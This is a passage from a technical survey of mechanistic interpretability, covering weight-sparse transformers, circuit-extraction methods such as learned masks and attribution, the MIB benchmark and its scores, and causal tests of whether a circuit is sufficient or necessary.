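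3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
4. A positive result raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative one raises that of the single quote.

Gao and colleagues tested the simplification that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value for all of the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from a zero ablation.

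The circuit's two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have only 41 edges in total, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that a researcher could find such a circuit by following the weights, without any task prompts. One of the nodes is also easy to interpret on ordinary code: it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose that node as a good example, and others in the circuit are less clear.

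This is a favourable case because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each one. They also removed leftover nodes by hand, so the 12 nodes are the result of both the pruning algorithm and manual editing. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain fully.

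One of these circuits tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name comes up again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues describe this account as partial.

### The bracket-counting circuit

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

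1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a value channel in layer 2, which acts as a bracket detector.
2. The head that this channel belongs to has a query near zero and constant keys, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is the average of the detector over the whole context, and it writes this average to a residual channel as a measure of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. If the depth is low, the head attends to a "sink", a fixed alternative that contributes nothing. If the depth is high enough, it attends to the text instead and raises the logit of the double bracket.

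Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets, so Gao and colleagues predicted two errors. Suppose the threshold in the last step is 0.15. Among ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit answers correctly. Adding an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the average to 0.2, so the circuit should wrongly close the list with two brackets. Lengthening a nested list to 20 tokens lowers the average to 0.1, so the circuit should wrongly close the list with one.

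Both predicted failures occurred. The full, unpruned model also failed on the long lists, and its errors closely tracked the value of the depth channel. This is stronger evidence than a low loss on the task's own prompts, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average over the context too, though other mechanisms could cause the same failure.

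The count of 7 nodes and 4 edges leaves a lot out. The six channels in the account have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also omitted 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Attention in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, apparently to amplify the signal from layer 2, but they removed this contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate.

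They checked that the layer 2 and layer 3 contributions were nearly redundant. Replacing the layer 3 contribution with a multiple of the layer 2 one raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero. They warn that this rescaling can hide real complexity if researchers use it freely. Pruning alone cannot make such replacements, so the sizes of hand-simplified circuits are not comparable with those of trained masks.

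### Explaining single weights

If each weight had a clear purpose, researchers could interpret a sparse model without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether MLP weights have such purposes. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with short Python functions, collecting 100 candidates per weight.

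To score a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ holds. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with it restored only where $f$ holds. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f)=\frac{L_\varnothing-L_f}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

A description counts as good if it recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it holds at no more than half of the positions. The last condition excludes descriptions so broad that they fit almost anything. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a good description. The "robust" column includes only weights whose description has a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

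| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the gap. The fairest comparison is between the two story models because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense one's.

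Removing a single weight from a dense model usually has a very small effect, so any description is hard to verify. This could explain some of the gap, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size.

Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no robust description. Some may need richer descriptions. For example, one weight in a string-closing circuit makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. Descriptions that could use only the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. With access to the eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Even a good description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

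### The cost of sparse training, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered at random don't form such blocks. On an H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and everything else on the chip about 60 trillion. During training, the program must also compute updates for all the weights, including the zeros, to decide which to keep. Gao and colleagues conclude that these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

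OpenAI sees two ways forward: cheaper training methods, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Bridges are a first attempt at the second. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with a small translator before every attention and MLP block that converts activations between the two. In addition to the usual language-modelling loss, training has three goals:

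- translated activations should match the real ones in both directions;
- a run that starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one should give the dense model's output;
- so should a run that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would work. A four-layer model has eight blocks, which gives 256 possible mixtures, but training covers only those that switch between sparse and dense once.

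To test the bridges, they gave a four-layer dense model a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they moved the channel for quote type towards its value on a single-quoted string, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that marks lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except` made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was smaller.

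These two examples show that the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest saving compute by training bridged models on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

### Small circuits without sparse pretraining

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a trained dense model and replace each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ is a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They then use attribution to choose circuits of these units.

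They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. This raised the language-modelling loss to 3.90, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 3.44. A model they trained sparse from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. On greater-than and gendered pronouns, the two had circuits of similar size. On IOI and docstring completion, ablating the sparse model's circuits barely reduced its score or raised it, while ablating the replacement's circuits did reduce its score.

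This is weak evidence about the models of Gao and colleagues. The sparse model here kept about 32% of its weights, far more than the 1 in 1,000 in theirs, and had no limit on activations. Its circuits were found by attribution, which did much worse than trained masks in the OpenAI work. Yan and colleagues also measured the loss of score in absolute terms, so a model that was already poor at IOI would have had little score to lose. The reduction in training data is the more convincing result.

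Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains the model to carry one behaviour through fewer edges. The original weights stay frozen, and an adapter, a small set of added weights, does the learning. Each round has three steps:

1. Score the remaining edges by attribution and remove the lowest 30%, giving them their values from the corrupted prompt.
2. Train the adapter so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output.
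3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than five points and perplexity, a measure of error on general text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the round and try a smaller cut.

In 30 of 32 task-model combinations, condensation found smaller circuits than EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at comparable accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the adapter accounts for most of the gain. The comparison does not include mask learning, which might have found smaller circuits than EAP-IG without changing the model. Condensation sometimes found larger circuits than EAP-IG. For docstring completion in one Qwen3 model, it kept 1,877 edges, while EAP-IG kept 798.

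In a very small circuit, a program can test every subset of the edges, which is infeasible in larger ones. A circuit with 13 edges, for example, has only 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar ran this test on 19 circuits and found that 11 were cardinally minimal within their own edges, meaning that no smaller subset of those edges was enough.

A condensed circuit is less certain to describe the original model, because the adapter can reroute the computation. On IOI, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them in the manual circuit, while an ordinary circuit of matched accuracy had 61 heads, 25 of them in the manual circuit. Condensation removed most of the heads outside the manual circuit, but also some that the original model is known to use, so Senthil Kumar calls the result a sufficient part of the known mechanism. However, in 10 of 11 cases, the condensed circuits predicted the original model's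 errors better than ordinary circuits with the same number of edges.

### Sparse weights without simpler circuits

Removing weights from a trained model takes much less compute than sparse pretraining, but it doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained vision transformer and briefly retrained the rest. Zhang then used step-function masks like those of Gao and colleagues to find a circuit for each of 100 image classes. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belonged to the class.

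The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but they included a slightly larger share of the nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0%. The circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights from the whole model. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around few connections, whereas later pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

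Each class's circuit contained weights that mattered particularly to that class. After pruning to 70% without retraining, Zhang put back the removed weights that lay inside a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' predicted probabilities, measured on a logarithmic scale. Putting back the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

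Zhang's study also shows that masks trained on labels instead of the model's decisions can learn a rule that the model doesn't use. When Zhang trained masks to give images of one class the label of an unrelated class, the masked model reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the nodes. Gao and colleagues also train on the correct answer, so the same risk applies to their circuits, although their circuits are far smaller.

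The measured size of a circuit also depended on the order of the training images. Circuits in one heavily pruned model appeared 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's when all images of the class came first, but only 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled. Two extractions with the same image order gave circuits of similar size, but their overlap was only 0.65, so about a fifth of each circuit's nodes were missing from the other. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of circuits rather than their particular nodes.

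## Comparing circuit sizes across methods

A circuit with 99% sparsity keeps 1% of the candidate parts, so its size depends on the type of part. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 850,000 weights (excluding the embeddings), 553 neurons and channels, 329 edges, or one or two heads and MLP blocks in total.

These figures don't convert easily into one another. A single head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, more than 1% of the total, so a circuit that keeps them all is less than 99% sparse in edges. Yet a circuit with few edges can include many components, as Edge Pruning's IOI circuit did with 82 of the 144 heads. A circuit in a larger model can also be sparser and still have more edges. The smaller of the two CodeLlama-13B circuits is more than 99.9% sparse, but it has at least 1,041 edges, about three times as many as a 99% sparse circuit in GPT-2 Small.

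### Size at equal faithfulness

A smaller circuit is no improvement if it reproduces the model less well. The invented numbers below give the KL divergence from the full model for circuits that two methods found at four sizes.

| Edges kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At a divergence limit of 0.40, method A needs 300 edges and method B needs 1,000. At a limit of 0.25, A needs 3,000 and B still needs 1,000. So neither method finds smaller circuits in general, and it would be meaningless to call A's 100-edge circuit 30 times smaller than B's 3,000-edge circuit.

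The units, ablation and data have to match too. Two papers that both count edges may differ in whether a head has one input or three, whether edges from the embeddings count, and whether edges that lead nowhere are deleted. Covering one IOI template is an easier task for a circuit than covering 30. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models meets these conditions, because they pruned both kinds of model in the same way to the same target loss.

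### Why masks lost to greedy search in 2023

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested how well ACDC and their adaptation of subnetwork probing recovered circuits that people had found by hand, and ACDC generally did better. A year later, Bhaskar and colleagues' edge masks outperformed ACDC on the harder tasks. The two studies masked different units, optimised the masks differently and used different main measures of success, and no published experiment has varied these one at a time.

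The change of units probably mattered most. The 2023 masks could not drop single edges. Suppose the true circuit is a chain of ten nodes in successive layers, with nine edges. A node mask that finds the right nodes still includes up to 45 edges, 36 of them wrong, and more training cannot remove them. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of units. They ran Matryoshka Attribution on both nodes and edges with the same loss, ablation and number of steps. Averaged over circuit sizes, the logit difference was 2.3 times the full model's with node masks and 6.6 times with edge masks.

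Optimisation also matters. In the same experiments, Edge Pruning reached only 2.5 times the full model's logit difference, although it used the same units and ablation as Matryoshka's edge masks. The choice of ablation explains less of the 2023 result. Miller and colleagues showed that it distorted the comparison on compiled toy models, but on language models both ACDC and the masks replaced removed parts with corrupted values.

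### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test for such methods in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The circuit part has four kinds of task:

- IOI;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt itself states;
- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, in an easy and a hard set.

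The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 Small can do only IOI, and some other combinations of task and model are also missing, which leaves 12. Every prompt has a fixed partner for interchange ablation, so all methods use the same prompt pairs. The leaderboard uses a private test set, and its IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

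A method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. For each size $k$, the benchmark computes a faithfulness $f(k)$, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if its logit difference equals the full model's. Two scores summarise the curve:

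$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so the best score is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

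*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD gets worse when a method correctly identifies parts that work against the answer. The method gives these parts high absolute scores and so includes them in its circuits, which lowers $f$. The objection is strongest for small circuits, which may contain the opposing parts without enough of the parts that normally outweigh them.

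### Mask methods at launch

Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling was the only mask method in the first results. It needed so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it on only three of the 12 combinations. The table compares its CMD on those three with that of four other methods.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
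| Activation patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The mask method did about as well as EAP-IG on IOI and clearly worse on multiple choice. EAP-IG had the best average on both scores across the whole benchmark. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and tested how well each method's ranking separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Uniform gradient sampling, the mask method, scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81.

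The choice of ablation mattered more than the choice among the better methods. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with interchange ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected interchange ablation to do better because the benchmark evaluates circuits with it.

They also found uniform gradient sampling less competitive on CPR, which is unsurprising because it trains circuits to match the model. Circuits that matched the model's logit difference at every size would have a CPR of 1. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the mask method scored 0.96, 0.98 and 1.08, which is close to ideal for describing the model.

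### Matryoshka Attribution's lead

By September 2026, a mask-learning method, the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution, led the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination, by 46% to 343%. On the public test set, it beat both EAP-IG and Edge Pruning on all 12 combinations.

The score is a CPR, so 5.6 means that the circuits' logit differences, measured from the fully ablated baseline, were on average 5.6 times the full model's. Since $|1-f|$ is at least $f-1$, CMD is at least CPR minus 1, so the average CMD of these circuits must be at least 4.6. A random ranking gets about 0.7, so the benchmark's leading entry is far worse than chance on CMD, the benchmark's own measure of how close circuits are to the model.

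This happens because the training objective maximises the logit difference instead of matching it to the model's. CMD and KL divergence are better metrics for comparing methods when the goal is to describe the model.

Attribution methods have also improved on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass through a transformer's nonlinear steps. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. But a method's rank on one score and one kind of unit is a poor guide to its rank on another. In Arora and colleagues' tests on whole heads and MLP blocks, RelP's average CPR was only 0.72, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients.

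### The area score's flaws and a log-scale alternative

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. One is that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for failures at others. A method with $f=2$ over half the range and $f=0$ over the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as a perfectly faithful method.

The other flaw is that the score measures area on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range, while those with 20% to 100% cover four-fifths. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its performance rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

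They therefore propose a score called compactness. Let $a_i$ be the share of prompts on which a circuit of size $k_i$ gives the right answer a higher logit than the partner prompt's answer. With $n$ sizes in increasing order,

$$\text{Compactness}=\frac{1}{\ln k_n-\ln k_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(\ln k_{i+1}-\ln k_i)\,\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}.$$

This is the average accuracy over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Circuits with up to 10% of the parts now determine two-thirds of the score. The table averages results for edges and for heads and blocks over MIB's 12 validation sets, and results for neurons over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed-sparsity masks are Edge Pruning for edges and its node version for the other units.

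| Units | Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edges | Fixed-sparsity mask | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Edges | Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Heads and blocks | Integrated gradients | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Heads and blocks | Fixed-sparsity mask | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Heads and blocks | Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
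| MLP neurons | Fixed-sparsity mask | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| MLP neurons | Matryoshka Attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |

Matryoshka Attribution has a large lead on CPR but not on compactness, where integrated gradients is ahead for edges and neurons and almost level for heads and blocks. When Matryoshka Attribution uses the logarithmic draw of circuit sizes described earlier, it becomes about level with integrated gradients on compactness for edges and slightly better for neurons (0.62), but its CPR for neurons falls from 6.22 to 3.90.

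Compactness measures only whether the circuit gets the right answer, so it misses partial effects and doesn't penalise a circuit that is far more confident than the model. It is also hard to compare between units. GPT-2 Small has 157 nodes, including the input, so the three smallest circuit sizes on the grid round down to zero nodes.

### Why one fixed sparsity isn't enough

Training a mask at one sparsity selects which parts to keep at that size. Once training has pushed the mask values of the kept parts towards 1 and the rest towards 0, the remaining differences are a poor guide to which kept parts would matter most in a much smaller circuit.

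The edge masks in the table had a target sparsity of 99%. A mask with perfect accuracy for circuits containing at least 1% of the edges, and zero accuracy for smaller ones, would have a compactness of about 0.72. The edge masks averaged 0.56. The neuron masks had a target sparsity of 90%, so about two-thirds of their score came from circuits smaller than the one they were trained for. The neuron masks scored lower than simple one-step attribution, which scored 0.48. For heads and blocks, the masks did better, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.15 for one-step attribution.

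Training a separate mask for each size removes most of this handicap. On heads and blocks, Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR over the node version of Edge Pruning shrank from 0.44 to 0.21 when Edge Pruning used a series of masks. The series still scored lower on ten of the 12 combinations, despite using far more compute. Fixed-sparsity masks therefore score low partly because one circuit is judged as if it were a complete ranking, so their low scores don't show that the circuit is poor at its own size.

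### IBCircuit: noise instead of partner prompts

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces removed parts with random noise, so it needs no corrupted prompts. Each switch blends its part's output with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the part's outputs in the current batch. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on the information the circuit receives from the model, a trade-off known as an information bottleneck. After training, the researcher chooses a maximum size and keeps the parts with the highest switch values.

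Bian and colleagues report smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods found on IOI and greater-than. These circuit sizes cannot be compared with sizes measured under interchange ablation, because noise also removes information that the two prompts of a pair would share. The method is most useful for behaviours without natural partner prompts. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues includes it for such behaviours and trains it for 1,000 epochs by default.

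### S3martCirc: sizes from a different test

*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each attention head or MLP neuron three trained coefficients instead of one switch. One is for being unimportant, one for passing information on, and one for transforming it. Training alternates between finding the important nodes and assigning their roles, which depend on how much a node changes the similarities between tokens. Removing the circuit for an acronym task reduced accuracy by 97.5% with this alternating training, but by 4.3% when Zheng and colleagues finished the search before assigning any roles.

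They evaluate with the complement test, so their figures show how much accuracy the model loses without the circuit. These are the results for IOI:

| Model | S3martCirc nodes | Accuracy lost | Activation patching nodes | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76 | 96% | 39 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 69% | 13 | 59% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16 | 100% | 12 | 33% |

Removing S3martCirc's circuits did more damage, but they were always larger, so the table doesn't show which method chooses better nodes at a given size. Removing 77 random nodes from GPT-2 Small did no damage, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. For Llama, the standard deviation over three runs was 42 percentage points.

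The comparison with other mask methods is weaker. IBCircuit found no connected circuit in GPT-2 Small, and removing its seven-node IOI circuit from Llama had no effect. A node version of Edge Pruning also scored zero everywhere. But the published sizes, standard deviations and scores for this Edge Pruning baseline are identical for the two tasks within each model, Llama and Qwen. Either the figures contain a copying error or the baseline's results did not depend on the task. Removing 16 nodes eliminated all accuracy, but those nodes may matter for any text, which a test on a second, unrelated task would reveal.

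### Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning

A single circuit size can be misleading if the model has several sufficient circuits. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to propose many subsets of components, and aims to find every subset that passes a test but would fail if anything were removed. The policy's only feedback is whether each subset passes, and the method doesn't use the model's gradients.

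The reward relies on the assumption that a sufficient circuit stays sufficient when parts are added, so an accepted subset also certifies every larger set that contains it. Each proposal earns credit for the sets that no other proposal in its batch certifies. In the three-part example from earlier, suppose a batch contains {c}, {a, b} and {a, c}, all of which produce the output. The method weights sets as if each part were present with probability 0.7.

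- {c} alone certifies the sets that contain c but not a, so it earns $0.7\times0.3=0.21$.
- {a, b} alone certifies the set with a and b but not c, so it earns $0.7\times0.7\times0.3=0.147$.
- {a, c} earns nothing, because {c} already certifies everything that it does.

This reward therefore favours keeping both minimal circuits, whereas one with a size penalty would favour only {c}. In a real network, adding a component can break a sufficient circuit, so Tsui and colleagues count only circuits that fail when any single component is removed. These circuits are locally minimal, but not necessarily the smallest.

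The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), and ten subjects from MMLU, a set of exam questions. A circuit passed if its KL divergence from the full model was below 20% of the divergence when every component was replaced. The method found about nine circuits per subject. For one subject it found 14, with a median size of 55 components. Those 14 circuits used 189 different components in total, and only seven components appeared in all of them.

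The reinforcement-learning circuits removed an average of 38% of the full-ablation divergence on new questions, compared with more than 80% on the prompts used to find them, so much of what they captured was specific to those prompts. Greedy search in the style of ACDC removed slightly more, 42%, but its circuits were whatever size the search stopped at. No other method, including a hard concrete mask, removed more than 15% with circuits the same size as the reinforcement-learning ones. Greedy search can evidently still beat a node mask, as it did in 2023, although it is unclear how well Tsui and colleagues tuned their mask.

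### Computing costs

The table compares the number of passes per task, mostly from Arora and colleagues' experiments. Each pass processes one prompt pair.

| Method | Units | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | edges | 500–5,000 backward |
| Matryoshka Attribution | heads and blocks | 500 backward |
| Matryoshka Attribution | edges | 5,000 backward |
| Edge Pruning, one sparsity | edges | 5,000 backward |
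| Uniform gradient sampling | edges | 7,000–114,000 backward |
| Activation patching | heads and blocks | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| ACDC on GPT-2 Small, 200 prompts | edges | up to 6.6 million forward |

The last row follows from one test per edge on every prompt. Forward passes take less compute than backward passes, but the difference is too small to change the order much. Memory can matter more than the number of passes, as it did for uniform gradient sampling on the larger models.

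These counts exclude the tuning runs, in which Arora and colleagues tried many learning rates and sparsity penalties on the validation sets for their own method and the main baselines. Some methods were also still improving. For example, running Matryoshka Attribution for ten times as many steps raised its CPR for heads and blocks from 2.06 to 2.30. A comparison should therefore give each method a similar total compute budget, including discarded runs.

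### Baselines for a claim about size

Integrated gradients is the most important baseline for a claim that a mask found an unusually small circuit. It takes little compute, needs little tuning, and often finds circuits as small as the masks do, or smaller. The researcher should run it with the same units and ablation as the mask, and find the smallest circuit that reaches the same KL divergence on held-out prompts. Testing random circuits of the same size shows how hard that divergence is to reach.

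The claim should give the range of sizes across the mask's repeated runs, not just the smallest. It also helps to remove each remaining part once and check whether the circuit still meets the limit. For a circuit of 329 edges, this takes 329 tests, far fewer than a full greedy search. If many parts are unnecessary, the published size mostly reflects where training stopped.

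## Testing a learned circuit with causal interventions

Training directly lowers a mask's loss, so a low loss is weak evidence about the model. Testing on new prompts helps, but mainly by ruling out overfitting to the training examples. For example, Arora and colleagues train with the logit difference and interchange ablation, and the MIB benchmark scores their circuits with the same metric and ablation. DiscoGP trains its mask so that the rest of the model fails at the task, so testing the rest of the model partly measures whether the optimisation succeeded. A result is stronger evidence if it uses a score, ablation or kind of intervention that wasn't used to train the mask.

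The table lists the tests in the order to run them. All of them apply to the definite circuit left after the final cut.

| Test | Question | Use on mask-learned circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Does the circuit alone behave like the model? | nearly every study, often with the score used in training |
| Necessity | Does the behaviour disappear without the circuit? | DiscoGP, which trains on it, and the circuits of Gao and colleagues, which don't |
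| Minimality | Does each kept part matter? | Edge Pruning, one edge at a time |
| Transfer | Does the result hold on other inputs and ablations? | single-fact masks on new phrasings, Matryoshka Attribution on other tasks |
| Ground truth | Does the method find a circuit known in advance? | Edge Pruning, uniform gradient sampling |
| Causal scrubbing | Do the parts carry the information claimed for them? | the original work tested explanations made by hand |
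| Hypothesis tests | How does the circuit compare with chance? | the study below covers only compiled and hand-found circuits |
| Certified estimates | How precise is the score? | the study below uses ACDC, attribution and manual circuits |

### Sufficiency: keep only the circuit

Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the average logit difference $y_C$. Let $y_M$ be the full model's value and $y_\varnothing$ the value with every part ablated. The normalised faithfulness is

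$$F=\frac{y_C-y_\varnothing}{y_M-y_\varnothing}.$$

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated one 0.5. A circuit that scores 3.2 has $F=2.7/3.5=0.77$, and one that scores 5.0 has $F=4.5/3.5=1.29$. The ideal value is 1, so the second circuit is a worse match, off by 0.29 rather than 0.23. It may be missing parts that suppress the answer. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues reports negative values of $F$ by default, because they mean that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

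The baseline $y_\varnothing$ depends on the ablation. Under interchange ablation, the fully ablated model gives the partner prompt's answer, so its logit difference might be −4.0 instead of 0.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.2 would then have $F=7.2/8.0=0.90$. Researchers should therefore publish the raw logit differences for the full model, the circuit, and the fully ablated model along with $F$.

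The score also depends on whether the ratio is computed before or after averaging. Arora and colleagues' formula computes the ratio for each prompt pair and then averages the ratios. Suppose the gap between the full and the ablated model is 4 on one pair and 0.1 on another, and the circuit recovers 3 and 0.5. The ratios are 0.75 and 5, which average 2.9, but dividing the total recovered by the total gap gives 0.85. Seth and colleagues mark the score as invalid when the gap is close to zero.

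Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the accuracy that the compactness score averages over circuit sizes, avoids both problems by counting only which answer wins. Let $y$ be the right answer to the clean prompt and $\tilde y$ the right answer to its partner. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{logit}_C(y)>\text{logit}_C(\tilde y)\}\big],$$

where $C$ runs on the clean prompt and all other parts take their partner values. The removed parts all favour $\tilde y$, so an empty circuit scores near 0 rather than 0.5. IIA treats a logit difference of 0.1 the same as one of 10, so it needs $F$ or the KL divergence beside it.

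The name IIA (interchange intervention accuracy) comes from causal abstraction, a theory in which an explanation is a simpler causal model that must respond to interventions as the network does. Geiger (2025) uses this theory to describe circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and trained binary masks in common terms. IIA originally meant the share of cases in which the network and the explanation give the same output after matching swaps inside both. That version is stricter because it also tests the effect of changing parts inside the circuit.

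Comparing a circuit's score with the scores of random circuits of the same size shows whether it is unusual. If the random circuits average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a circuit that scores 3.2 is 8.7 standard deviations above their mean. Passing this test shows that the kept parts can produce the behaviour with the chosen replacements for the other parts, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

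### Necessity: remove the circuit

The complement test reverses the intervention. With $y_{M\setminus C}$ for the model without the circuit, the damage on the same scale is

$$D=\frac{y_M-y_{M\setminus C}}{y_M-y_\varnothing}.$$

In the example, a remainder at 0.6 gives $D=0.97$. The model then depends on something in the circuit, but perhaps only on a few general-purpose parts. Yu and colleagues removed the heads of their IOI circuit one layer at a time. In most layers, accuracy fell further than when they removed ACDC's heads, especially in the lower layers. But every later layer depends on the lower ones, so some of that loss could be general damage. Testing the model on an unrelated task and removing random circuits of the same size control for this.

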